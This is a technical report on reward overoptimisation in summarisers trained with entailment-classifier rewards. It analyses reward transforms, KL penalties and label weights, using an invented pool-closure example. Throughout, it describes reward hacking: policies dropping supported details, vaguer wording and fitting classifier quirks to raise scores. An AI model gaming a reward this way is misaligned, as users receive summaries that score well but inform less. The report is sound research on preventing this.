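# Reward overoptimisation in entailment-based rewards for summarisation

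## Summaries, entailment classifiers and training by reward

Automatic summarisation condenses a text into a shorter one that keeps its main information. Extractive systems copy sentences from the source, while abstractive systems, which today are neural language models, write new ones, some of which the source doesn't support. In *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) cite studies from 2019 and 2020 that found such errors in up to 30% of summaries. One remedy is reinforcement learning. An entailment classifier, a model that estimates whether one text follows from another, scores each summary against its source, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Reducing unsupported statements raises the score, but so do other changes, some of which make the summary worse. Reward overoptimisation occurs when the score keeps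 rising but the summaries stop improving.

### One source, three summaries

Take an invented news item:

> The council of Marden voted on Tuesday to close the town's swimming pool in March. It cited a repair bill of £2 million and a halving of visitor numbers since 2019. A residents' group plans to challenge the decision in court.

Here are three summaries of it, with names for later use.

- The informative summary: "Marden's council has voted to close the town pool in March, citing a £2 million repair bill and falling visitor numbers; a residents' group plans a court challenge."
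- The embellished summary: "Marden's council has voted to close the town pool, which opened in 1974, citing a £2 million repair bill."
- The near-empty summary: "A council held a vote."

A summary is factually consistent when the source supports every statement in it. The informative summary and the near-empty summary are both consistent, but the embellished summary is not, because it includes one date that the source does not support.

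If the pool did open in 1974, the embellished summary would be true but still inconsistent with the source, because consistency depends only on the two texts. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) made this distinction in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, which examined single-sentence news summaries. They separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent information in the source, from extrinsic hallucinations, which add information that a reader could not infer from it. More than 70% of the summaries contained at least one of the two types, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false. The rest were true, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) allows that such additions could improve a summary. A reward that penalises every unsupported detail will discourage true additions along with false ones. That looks like a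 good trade on the 2020 figures, but it may be a worse one now, because Maynez and colleagues found the highest share of true additions in models with general pretraining, which all current summarisers have.

Human-written summaries can fail the consistency test too. Many of the experiments in this field use XSum, a collection of about 200,000 BBC articles that treats each article's opening sentence as the summary of the rest. Journalists often put facts in the opening that they do not repeat, so a model that imitates these summaries learns to add facts that the source does not contain. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that only 20% of XSum's reference summaries follow from their source.

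The near-empty summary has the opposite fault, and summaries like it occur in practice. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked paid labellers to rate summaries of Reddit posts from 1 to 7 for accuracy (whether the post supports the summary's statements), coverage (how much of the important information the summary includes), coherence (how easily it reads on its own) and overall quality. Coverage corresponds to informativeness and coherence roughly to fluency. A woman wrote one post after forgetting to give one boss her schedule from a second job. A model without summarisation training produced "I royally screwed up and I don't know what to do." This summary got 7 for accuracy, 7 for coherence, 3 for coverage and 2 overall. Readers also don't always put accuracy first. In a comparison that the researchers picked to show the conflict, four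 of seven labellers preferred a summary with an inaccurate claim about the writer's doubts to one that was wholly accurate but missed the gist.

### From labels to probabilities

ROUGE, the older automatic measure of summary quality, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written reference. It detects few factual errors. Huang and colleagues give the example of two sentences about a holiday in Hawaii that differ only in the word "not", so almost all the words match but the meanings are opposite. Researchers therefore turned to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

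The premise is the text taken as given, and the hypothesis is the text being tested against it. A three-label classifier assigns entailment (the premise supports the hypothesis), contradiction (the premise rules it out) or neutral (the premise does neither). With the Marden article as premise, "The pool will close in March" is entailed, "The council voted to keep the pool open" is a contradiction, and "The pool opened in 1974" is neutral. To check a summary, researchers commonly use the source as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis. One neutral date should then be enough to prevent the embellished summary from being labelled entailment. In this scheme, intrinsic errors correspond to contradiction and extrinsic errors to neutral.

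Some classifiers have only two labels. Roit and colleagues used one that outputs the character 1 for entailment and 0 for everything else, so an unsupported opening date and a wrong closing date get the same label. In this report, "incorrect labels" means neutral and contradiction in a three-label classifier, and "not entailed" in a two-label one.

Behind the label stands a probability. The classifier computes a raw score *z* for each label, and the softmax function converts the scores by raising *e* to each of them and dividing by the total:

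p(label) = exp(z_label) / sum of exp(z) over all labels

Scores of 3 for entailment, 1 for neutral and −1 for contradiction give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Apart from rounding, the probabilities sum to one, so any rise in the entailment probability requires an equal fall in the combined probability of neutral and contradiction. The 0.87 is the probability the classifier assigns to entailment for the summary as a whole, not the share of the summary's statements that the source supports.

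This arrangement does not reward a summary for being informative. The Marden article entails the near-empty summary as surely as the informative one, so a good classifier should give both a probability close to 1. Roit and colleagues acknowledged before running their experiments that entailment alone may miss coherence and relevance, and that a policy could exploit this by copying the source or leaving out detail.

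### Training a summariser by reward

Training usually starts from a summariser that has already learned from human-written examples. This is the anchor model. A copy of it, the policy, goes through the further training, which in the set-up of Roit and colleagues repeats a short loop:

1. The policy writes a summary of a source text, drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from its probability distribution.
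2. The classifier scores the finished summary. Tokens along the way earn no entailment reward, because the classifier needs complete, grammatical text.
3. An update to the policy's parameters makes the summary likelier if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. A second network, the value network, supplies the expectation.
4. A KL penalty, which forms part of the reward, charges the policy for moving away from the anchor model.

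No reference summary enters the loop, so it can run on texts that nobody has summarised.

The penalty has a simple form. Stiennon and colleagues write the full reward for a summary *y* of a source *x* as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where *r* is the score from the reward model, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the summary, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the anchor model gives to it, and β sets the price. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the anchor to write a certain summary, the logarithm is about 2.3, and at β = 0.05, the value in their main runs, the summary forfeits about 0.12 of reward. Averaged over summaries that the policy itself writes, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in units called nats. It is zero at the start of training, when the two models are identical.

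According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing and keeps its outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. With an entailment reward, the penalty is also the only part of the set-up that preserves the policy's tendency to select what matters in an article.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also recurs in this literature. It samples a group of outputs for the same input and scores each one by its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. This comparison replaces the value network, so training makes an output more likely only if its reward is above the group's mean.

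Best-of-*n* selection generates *n* summaries of a source and keeps the one with the highest reward, without training the summariser. The resulting KL divergence from the original model is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.2 nats for 8 candidates and 5.2 for 512.

### When the reward stops tracking quality

An entailment probability is a proxy, a number that is easy to compute and stands in for a quality that is hard to judge. Overoptimisation means raising a proxy reward past the point where the quality it stands for stops improving or falls, and "reward hacking" refers to the behaviours that raise the reward in this way. The general principle is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job and suffer from the same spurious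 correlations, but that one must not replace the other. Gehrmann also considers an unhackable reward model probably impossible. Entailment classifiers have served in both roles, as researchers first used them to evaluate summaries and later used them as rewards. Once a policy has trained against a classifier, a high score from that classifier is weak evidence of quality, so evaluation needs a held-out checker, a classifier or judge that was not used in training.

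The classic measurements of overoptimisation used a different kind of reward model, one trained on human preferences to score a text's overall quality. These measurements are a precedent for entailment rewards, but their numbers do not carry over.

In the earlier case, Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on labellers' choices between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained a series of policies against an early version of it, varying β so that some policies stayed near the supervised model and others moved far from it, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers' preference for the policies' summaries fell while the reward model kept predicting gains, and eventually its predictions were anti-correlated with labellers' preferences.

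Samples from a policy at a KL divergence of 250 nats show the kind of text that earned a high reward. The two policies in the team's main results were at 14 and 18 nats. For a post that a person had summarised as a 28-year-old man in San Jose wanting to learn gymnastics, the policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Many of the samples have a run of question marks in the middle and a misspelt plea for help at the end, yet they still convey the rough gist of the posts. Anyone who read a few of them would notice the failure at once, but might not notice at once that a summary merely lacks detail.

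The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. An entailment reward, by contrast, is likely to favour shorter summaries, because each added statement may go beyond the source. Overoptimisation also occurs with metrics that are not learned. When the researchers used best-of-n selection to maximise ROUGE, human preference peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than with their reward models.

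Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set out to measure the whole curve. Human labels cost too much for that many measurements, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, played the part of the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general written instructions. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from those labels, and the researchers then optimised against a proxy while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score *R* set to zero at the start, the fitted curves are

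best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α controls how fast the gold score rises at first, and β controls how strongly it is pulled back down. This β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient above. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or the best of roughly 150 candidates. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), though Gao and colleagues caution that this formula probably fails very close to the origin, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction then held at n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement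 learning formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality.

If a proxy were just the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, harder optimisation would raise the gold score by less than the proxy score suggested, but would never lower it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in gold score mainly to text unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy's score will keep rising with length after extra length has stopped helping. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage. Policy size mattered little. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though this comparison covers only two sizes. The design's weakness is that the gold model is itself a reward model of the same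 family as the proxies, so any error it shares with a proxy would not show up in the curve. The same worry applies to a held-out checker that resembles the classifier in the reward.

At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with the KL penalty as without it. The penalty only halted the policy sooner, much as stopping the training early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. If it also holds for entailment rewards, the penalty determines how far a summariser moves along the curve, and only changing the reward can shift the peak.

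## How a classifier's probability becomes a reward

The same entailment classifier can produce quite different rewards, depending on which text serves as the premise, how much of the summary the classifier reads at once, at which token the policy receives its reward, and how the entailment probability *p* is transformed before it is used in training. These choices determine which summaries score best, and so which behaviour training reinforces.

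### The premise and the hypothesis

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, used the human-written reference summary as the premise instead of the source, which is the usual choice. On CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles with short highlights, their classifier estimated the probability that the reference entailed each sentence of the generated summary, and they averaged these probabilities. They argued that the source entails the reference, so whatever follows from the reference also follows from the source. Using the full article as the premise worked less well, most likely because entailment classifiers had not been trained on premises that long.

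The argument fails when the source does not entail the reference. On XSum, where most references contain unsupported facts, this reward would give credit for the same unsupported facts in the policy's summaries. It also gives little credit for a statement that the source supports but the reference leaves out. If the reference for the Marden article covered only the vote and the closing date, a correct mention of the court challenge would count as neutral. This is partly useful because it pulls the policy towards what a human writer thought important.

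Roit and colleagues used the source as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis. Their 11-billion-parameter classifier scored each summary in a single pass. XSum summaries are one sentence long, so scoring the whole summary is the same as scoring its sentence. The choice between the two matters more for longer summaries, because one unsupported clause among five sentences should bring *p* for the whole summary close to zero, however well supported the other four sentences are.

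A finer-grained alternative appears in *Multi-Perspective Abstractive Answer Summarization* by Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), which deals with summaries of answers from the web forum Yahoo! Answers. The reward compares each summary sentence with every source sentence, keeps the highest entailment probability, and averages over the *N* sentences of the summary:

R(x, y) = (1/N) · sum over summary sentences *i* of [ max over source sentences *s* of p(s, yᵢ) ]

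To support using short premises, the researchers ran a ranking test with 377 examples, in which a classifier had to score a faithful sentence above an unfaithful one. Their classifier ranked 78.6% of the examples correctly when the premise was the whole article, 85.0% when it was the best-matching article sentence, and 89.8% when it was the single source sentence supplied by the test. *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) applies the same best-match average to question answering over retrieved documents, but replaces the entailment probability with a weighted sum of all three label probabilities. It uses the resulting score to guide a search among candidate answers.

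Best-match scoring gives low scores to summaries that combine facts from several source sentences, a weakness that the ranking test could not reveal. The informative summary of the Marden article takes the vote from the article's first sentence, the repair bill from the second and the court challenge from the third. No single sentence supports all three, so even the best match scores poorly, whereas a copy of the first sentence would score close to 1. Pasunuru and Bansal rejected sentence-to-sentence scoring for a related reason, that one summary sentence may compress several source sentences. Training on best matches therefore rewards a policy for staying within one source sentence at a time, which brings it nearer to copying.

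Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, took an intermediate approach. They trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages and checked each sentence with a classifier that gives the probability that the passages support it. The classifier reads long passages in chunks and keeps the highest probability. An answer sentence can therefore draw on several source sentences, but only if they fall in the same chunk.

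### When the policy receives the reward

The entailment reward of Roit and colleagues arrives only with the end-of-sequence token, so it does not show which words caused a low score. The learning algorithm has to infer that from many samples, with the help of the value network. The researchers also summed the KL penalty over the summary and applied it once, at the end, because this made training more stable than applying it token by token.

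They also considered other consistency checks that could locate errors within a summary. Some generate questions about the summary and compare the answers found in it with those found in the source. A mismatched answer shows which words are wrong, so the reward could penalise exactly those tokens. These methods are slower because they must generate questions and answers for every summary. Checks that compare blocks of sentences could also help with long summaries.

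Pham and colleagues assign a reward to each sentence, and every token in the sentence receives that reward. This avoids penalising a good sentence for a bad one elsewhere in the summary, but it doesn't help with one-sentence summaries. The embellished summary of the Marden article is a single sentence with a sound main clause and one unsupported date, and both schemes would penalise the whole sentence.

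### Four transforms of the probability

Four functions for turning *p* into a reward appear in this literature. None of them rewards a summary with a lower *p* more than one with a higher *p*, but they differ in slope, which is the extra reward per unit of extra probability. Although training never differentiates the classifier, the slope matters because the policy's update depends on the difference in reward between sampled summaries. In the table, κ is a threshold, set to 0.5 for the worked values, and logarithms are natural.

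| Reward | Range | Slope | p = 0.1 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| log p | −∞ to 0 | 1/p | −2.30 | −0.51 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| 1 if p ≥ κ, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 | 0, with a jump at κ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| max(0, 1 − log p / log κ) | 0 to 1 | 0 below κ; 1/(p log(1/κ)) above | 0 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

Pasunuru and Bansal used the untransformed *p*, as did Fabbri and colleagues. An improvement of 0.01 is worth the same wherever it occurs.

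Roit and colleagues use log *p* as the reward. A rise in *p* from 0.10 to 0.11 increases the reward by about 0.095, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.91 increases it by only 0.011, so the same gain in probability counts most for the worst summaries. The reward also has no lower limit, and a summary with *p* = 0.0001 scores −9.2. Because the researchers rescale each batch so that the advantages (how far each summary's reward was above or below what was expected) have a standard deviation of about one, a few such summaries could shrink the differences among all the others.

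The threshold ignores degrees of confidence. Pham and colleagues describe the usual reward in question answering as the share of an answer's sentences that pass the threshold. A sentence with a probability of 0.51 adds as much to this reward as one at 0.99, and raising a sentence from 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing. If each summary's reward is either 0 or 1 and all the summaries in a GRPO group pass, every reward equals the group's mean and the group contributes no entailment signal.

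The fourth transform, the graded credit of Pham and colleagues, is zero up to the threshold and then rises to 1 at certainty. With κ = 0.5, the rising part equals 1 + log₂ *p*, which is the log *p* curve stretched vertically by a factor of 1.44 and moved up by one. Its shape therefore differs from that of Roit and colleagues' log *p* reward only below the threshold, where it stays flat while log *p* falls steeply as *p* approaches zero. Its slope is about 2.9 just above the threshold and decreases to about 1.4 at *p* = 1. Pham and colleagues prove that no other function linear in log *p* equals 0 at the threshold and 1 at certainty.

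They also compared graded credit with the threshold directly, changing only that part of their training method for question answering. A separate judge model then checked the sentences that the trained model had written itself rather than copied. The share it found unsupported was higher with the threshold on all five question sets, for example 4.6% against 4.0% on one and 4.4% against 3.7% on another, while copying stayed about the same. The differences are between 0.3 and 0.7 percentage points and come from two or three training runs of one model, so their consistent direction is more persuasive than their size. Nobody has shown that the gain from graded credit carries over to summarisation.

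### The full reward and its ideal optimum

Roit and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with entailment feedback (RLEF). It combines the entailment reward and the KL penalty in one weighted sum. For a summary *y* of a source *x*, the reward is

R(x, y) = (1 − α) log p(x, y) + α log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

where π is the policy, π₀ is the anchor model and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on staying close to the anchor. (It has nothing to do with the α in the overoptimisation curves of Gao and colleagues.) Dividing through by 1 − α gives the form that Stiennon and colleagues use, with a penalty coefficient β = α/(1 − α). The two main RLEF policies have α = 0.1 and α = 0.2, which correspond to β of about 0.11 and 0.25.

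A short derivation shows what this reward asks for. Suppose that the policy could take any probability distribution over summaries of a given source. Its expected reward is the sum over all summaries of

π(y|x) · [(1 − α) log p(x, y) + α log π₀(y|x) − α log π(y|x)]

Dividing by α and collecting the logarithms turns each term into

π(y|x) · log [w(y) / π(y|x)], where w(y) = π₀(y|x) · p(x, y)^((1−α)/α)

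The weights *w* do not sum to one, so let *Z* be their total and let π\*(y|x) = w(y)/Z. The expected reward divided by α then equals log *Z* minus the KL divergence of π from π\*. *Z* does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible policy is therefore

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · p(x, y)^((1−α)/α) / Z

The exponent is 9 at α = 0.1 and 4 at α = 0.2. If the anchor model is equally likely to write two summaries, one with *p* = 0.9 and the other with *p* = 0.5, the ideal policy at α = 0.1 writes the first 1.8⁹, or about 198, times as often as the second. At α = 0.2 the factor is 1.8⁴, or about 10.5, so doubling α makes the preference almost twenty times weaker.

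Since the formula multiplies the anchor's probabilities, the ideal policy partly keeps the anchor's tendencies. If the anchor writes the informative summary of the Marden article 1,000 times as often as the near-empty one, and the classifier gives them 0.90 and 0.99 respectively, the near-empty summary gains only a factor of 2.4 on the informative one at α = 0.1. The informative summary remains more than 400 times as common. But if the classifier misjudges a paraphrase and gives the informative summary 0.5, the near-empty one gains a factor of about 470, and the ideal policy writes the informative summary only about twice as often. The anchor's protection against uninformative summaries therefore depends on how reliably the classifier recognises good ones.

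No real policy reaches this optimum exactly. The RLEF runs lasted 20,000 steps, the first 5,000 of which only prepared the value network, and one set of parameters had to serve every source. The α = 0.2 policy also sampled its summaries at a temperature of 0.3, which concentrates generation on the most likely tokens and is not included in the formula. The optimum is best read as the direction in which training pushes the policy. Pham and colleagues conclude from the same kind of formula that the optimum favours whatever raises the reward, however strong the KL penalty is, so a stronger penalty shrinks the genuine improvement as well as the exploit.

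### Reasons for taking the logarithm

The optimum also gives a principled reason to use log *p* as the reward. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derive this transform from the goal that the model should write what the anchor would write, given that the output is good. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output under this condition is proportional to the anchor's probability of writing it multiplied by the probability that it is good. A KL-penalised optimum has this form only if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the output is good.

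When a reward model is trained on single outputs with yes-or-no labels, the right transform is log *p*. An entailment classifier is such a model if "good" means "entailed by the source". With α = 0.5, the exponent on *p* in the RLEF optimum is 1, and the ideal policy behaves as if it drew a summary from the anchor, kept it with probability *p*, and otherwise drew again. With α = 0.1, the policy behaves as if it kept a summary with probability *p*⁹, as though the summary had to pass nine independent checks, so RLEF filters much more strictly than Bayes' rule alone would.

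Wang and colleagues were mainly concerned with reward models that learn from human preferences, whose raw scores behave like log odds, log [p/(1 − p)], which have no upper limit. In their example, one response has a 0.99 probability of beating a reference answer and another has 0.999. Using the raw score as the reward raises the likelihood of the better response relative to the other by a factor of about 10, while using the logarithm of the probability raises it by a factor of 1.01. People would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and the reward model probably cannot measure it reliably. Using the log odds of entailment as the reward would be the equivalent mistake with an entailment classifier. The next table shows how much likelier the ideal policy at α = 0.1 makes the better of two summaries when the anchor produces both equally often.

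| Reward | p = 0.4 against 0.1 | p = 0.9 against 0.5 | p = 0.99 against 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 15 | 37 | 2.2 |
| log p | 262,144 | 198 | 2.4 |
| 1 if p ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| graded credit, κ = 0.5 | 1 | about 2,060 | 3.4 |
| log odds | about 10 million | about 390 million | about 2.4 billion |

Doubling a reward has the same effect as halving the penalty, so the pattern along each row matters more than the size of the numbers. The largest factor for log *p* is among summaries that the classifier mostly rejects, while for graded credit it is just above the threshold. For log odds, the largest factor is between two summaries that the classifier already accepts, and a policy optimised for that difference would be fitting the classifier's quirks.

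Experiments with chat assistants support the transform. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to be helpful and, separately, to be harmless. For each prompt, they subtracted a reference score from the raw reward, converted the difference to a probability, and took its logarithm. For helpfulness, the reference was the 85th percentile of scores among the starting model's own responses. At every KL distance, policies trained on the transformed reward beat the starting model more often than policies trained on the raw reward. They also relied less on two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional. One of the two evaluators was trained on the same preference data as the reward model, so it may share some of the reward model's errors, but the other, a separate prompted language model, gave the same ordering.

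Without the reference score, the logarithm did worse than no transform, because preference scores have no fixed zero and can shift by any amount from one prompt to the next. RLEF does not have this problem because an entailment probability has a fixed scale.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), which also concerns rewards learned from human preferences, recommends a bounded reward that grows quickly at first and then levels off. In its experiments, lowering the ceiling on the reward reduced hacking. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced hacking; it lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, as expected if the policy had passed its peak win rate under the weaker penalty. When the reward curve started almost flat, then rose and levelled off abruptly, the policy learned slowly and hacking followed later. This result counts against a 0/1 threshold,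 which is an extreme version of that curve, though the experiments did not include entailment rewards. Log *p* fits the recommendation at the top of its range, where it levels off, but it has no lower bound. The graded credit is bounded above and below, but it is flat for any summary that starts below the threshold.

### Why omission raises the reward

The informative summary of the Marden article contains five details: the vote to close the pool, the month, the repair bill, the fall in visitor numbers and the planned court challenge. Suppose the classifier accepts each detail with probability *q*, independently of the others, and accepts the summary only if it accepts every detail. For a summary with *k* details, *p* is then *q*<sup>*k*</sup>.

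With *q* = 0.9, five details give *p* = 0.59, four give 0.66 and three give 0.73. Each deletion divides *p* by *q*, which adds 0.105 to log *p*. If the anchor is equally likely to write the versions with five and three details, the ideal RLEF policy writes the shorter one about 6.7 times as often at α = 0.1 and 2.3 times as often at α = 0.2. This happens only because the classifier is not quite certain of the details, even though the source supports all five.

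At α = 0.1, dropping a detail with *q* = 0.99 makes a summary about 1.1 times likelier, while dropping one with *q* = 0.5 makes it 512 times likelier. Training therefore removes the details with the lowest *q* first. This helps when *q* is low because the source lacks the detail, as with the opening date in the embellished summary. It does harm when the source supports the detail but the classifier has trouble confirming it. To confirm "falling visitor numbers", for instance, the classifier must infer a fall from a halving since 2019. Replacing such a detail with something vaguer also raises the reward, because "costly repairs" is less likely to be wrong than "a £2 million repair bill". Roit and colleagues found both kinds of change when they examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label had changed during training, with omissions in 27 and broader wording in 13.

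Real classifiers do not judge details independently. They read the whole summary in one pass, and a classifier that is accurate on one detail of an article may well be accurate on the next. If the judgements are positively correlated, *p* falls more slowly than *q* to the power *k*, and omitting a detail raises the reward by less than these figures suggest. Even without independence, deleting a statement cannot lower *p* if the probabilities are consistent, because five statements cannot all be supported more often than three of them are. But a neural classifier's probabilities need not be consistent, so a deletion may lower its score for some summaries.

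The transforms change how much the reward rises when details are deleted. Cutting the summary from five details to three raises the untransformed *p* by 0.14 and more than doubles the graded credit with κ = 0.5, from 0.24 to 0.54. With a threshold at 0.5, the same cut adds no reward because both versions pass. At seven details, however, *p* falls to 0.48, and deleting one detail earns the full reward.

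Averaging over sentences removes part of the incentive to leave out details. If every detail has its own sentence and *q* = 0.9 throughout, the average is 0.9 for both five sentences and three. Dropping a sentence that scores below the average still raises the reward. In an example from Pham and colleagues, an answer with two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence scores 2/3 under the threshold reward, and 1 without the unsupported sentence. The score rises by the same amount if that sentence was correct and the checker wrongly rejected it.

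In 2018, Pasunuru and Bansal noticed that very short sentences could get misleadingly high entailment scores, so they multiplied the average probability by the number of tokens in the generated summary divided by the number in the reference. If the five-detail summary is as long as the reference, it keeps its score of 0.59. A three-detail version at three-fifths of the length falls from 0.73 to 0.44, so the longer summary now scores higher. However, the correction needs a reference summary and measures length rather than content. The multiplier also has no cap. Adding a sentence that scores as well as the rest leaves the average unchanged but increases the multiplier, so the reward rises even if the sentence repeats what the summary already covers.

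Wang and colleagues' rule for combining rewards can count informativeness directly. It adds the logarithms of two models' probabilities that an output is good in two respects. If the two judgements are independent for a given output, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the output is good in both. In their example, one response scores 0.9 for each property and another scores 0.45 and 0.99. Adding log odds rates them equally, whereas adding log probabilities makes the balanced response about 1.8 times likelier when the exponent is 1. A near-empty summary with 0.99 for entailment and 0.05 for informativeness would have a combined probability of about 0.05, against 0.81 for a summary with 0.9 for each. The remaining difficulty is finding a measure of informativeness that a policy cannot exploit in turn.

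## What weighting the incorrect labels does

One way to make an entailment reward stricter is to subtract a penalty proportional to the probability that the classifier gives to the incorrect labels. This penalty can change which of two summaries scores higher only if the classifier has three labels rather than two, and neutral and contradiction carry different weights.

### Two labels

Let *p* be the entailment probability and λ the weight on "not entailed". Because the two probabilities sum to one, the reward is

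p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

A summary with a higher *p* gets a higher reward whatever the value of λ. At λ = 1, summaries with *p* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.9 score 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0.6 and 0.9, so the gap between them doubles.

Doubling every gap has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. For a reward *r* and a penalty coefficient β, the ideal policy gives each summary a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r/β). (The RLEF optimum is the case in which *r* is log *p*.) With the weighted reward this becomes

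π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp[(1 + λ)p/β]

The constant −λ drops out because it multiplies every summary's probability by the same factor. A weight of λ with coefficient β therefore gives the same ideal policy as no weight with coefficient β/(1 + λ). If Gao and colleagues' finding about the KL penalty holds for entailment rewards, a larger λ moves the policy further along the overoptimisation curve without moving the peak.

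That extra distance can make the policy more likely to drop supported details, even though the penalty is meant for unsupported statements. For example, the earlier summaries with five and three supported details have *p* = 0.59 and *p* = 0.73 respectively. With *p* itself as the reward and β = 1/9 (equivalent to α = 0.1 in RLEF), if the anchor writes both versions equally often, the ideal policy writes the shorter one 3.5 times as often as the longer one at λ = 0 and 12 times as often at λ = 1.

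GRPO can cancel even this effect. In a group of four summaries with *p* = 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the standardised rewards at λ = 0 are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. At λ = 1 the raw rewards are 0.8, 0.4, 0 and −0.4. Their spacing and standard deviation both double, so the standardised rewards stay the same. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of GRPO in which the KL penalty is a separate term outside the standardised reward, so λ has no effect. If the KL penalty is part of the reward before standardisation, λ still shifts the balance between the entailment reward and the penalty. Fabbri and colleagues rescale their rewards to run from 0 to 1, and this kind of rescaling also cancels λ.

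The weight λ matters if the reward is a sum over sentences. Each sentence then adds (1 + λ)pᵢ − λ, which is positive only if pᵢ is above λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 0 every extra sentence raises the reward, however doubtful it is. At λ = 1 a sentence raises the reward only if its probability is above 0.5, and at λ = 3 only if it is above 0.75. An average over sentences has no such fixed cut-off.

Logarithms are another exception. Subtracting λ(1 − p) from the log *p* reward keeps the order of the summaries and only increases the slope. Subtracting λ log(1 − p) also keeps the order, but the slope grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. At λ = 1 the result is the log odds of entailment.

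### Three labels

Write *e*, *n* and *c* for the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction, with weight λ on contradiction and μ on neutral. Replacing *n* by 1 − *e* − *c* gives

e − λc − μn = (1 + μ)e − (λ − μ)c − μ

When λ and μ are equal, the term in *c* vanishes and the reward ranks summaries by entailment alone, so the weights affect the ranking only when they differ.

The table compares two summaries of the same source. For summary A, the classifier gives 0.50 to entailment, 0.10 to neutral and 0.40 to contradiction. For summary B, it gives 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05. The last column shows how many times as often the ideal policy writes the winner as the loser, if β = 1/9 and the anchor writes both equally often. The bottom row uses the weights of *Self-Correcting RAG*, the question-answering system that searches among candidate answers.

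| λ (contradiction) | μ (neutral) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Winner | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | A | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.35 | B | 9.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 | −0.20 | A | 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.32 | 0.19 | B | 98 |

Penalising contradiction alone reverses the order, and adding an equal penalty on neutral restores it.

Any pair of weights is easier to judge after rescaling, so that a certain contradiction is worth 0 and a certain entailment is worth 1. The reward then reads

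(1 + λ)(e + wn) − λ, where w = (λ − μ)/(1 + λ)

The ranking depends only on *w*, the credit for a neutral statement. It is 0 when the weights are equal, 0.5 at λ = 1 and μ = 0, and 0.6 in *Self-Correcting RAG*. Summary B ranks above summary A once *w* exceeds 0.22, which requires a λ of only about 0.29 when μ = 0. GRPO cancels the factor 1 + λ but not *w*.

As λ grows with μ fixed at zero, *w* approaches 1, so a larger penalty on contradiction brings the reward for an unsupported statement closer to the reward for a supported one.

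### Why a penalty on contradiction alone is risky

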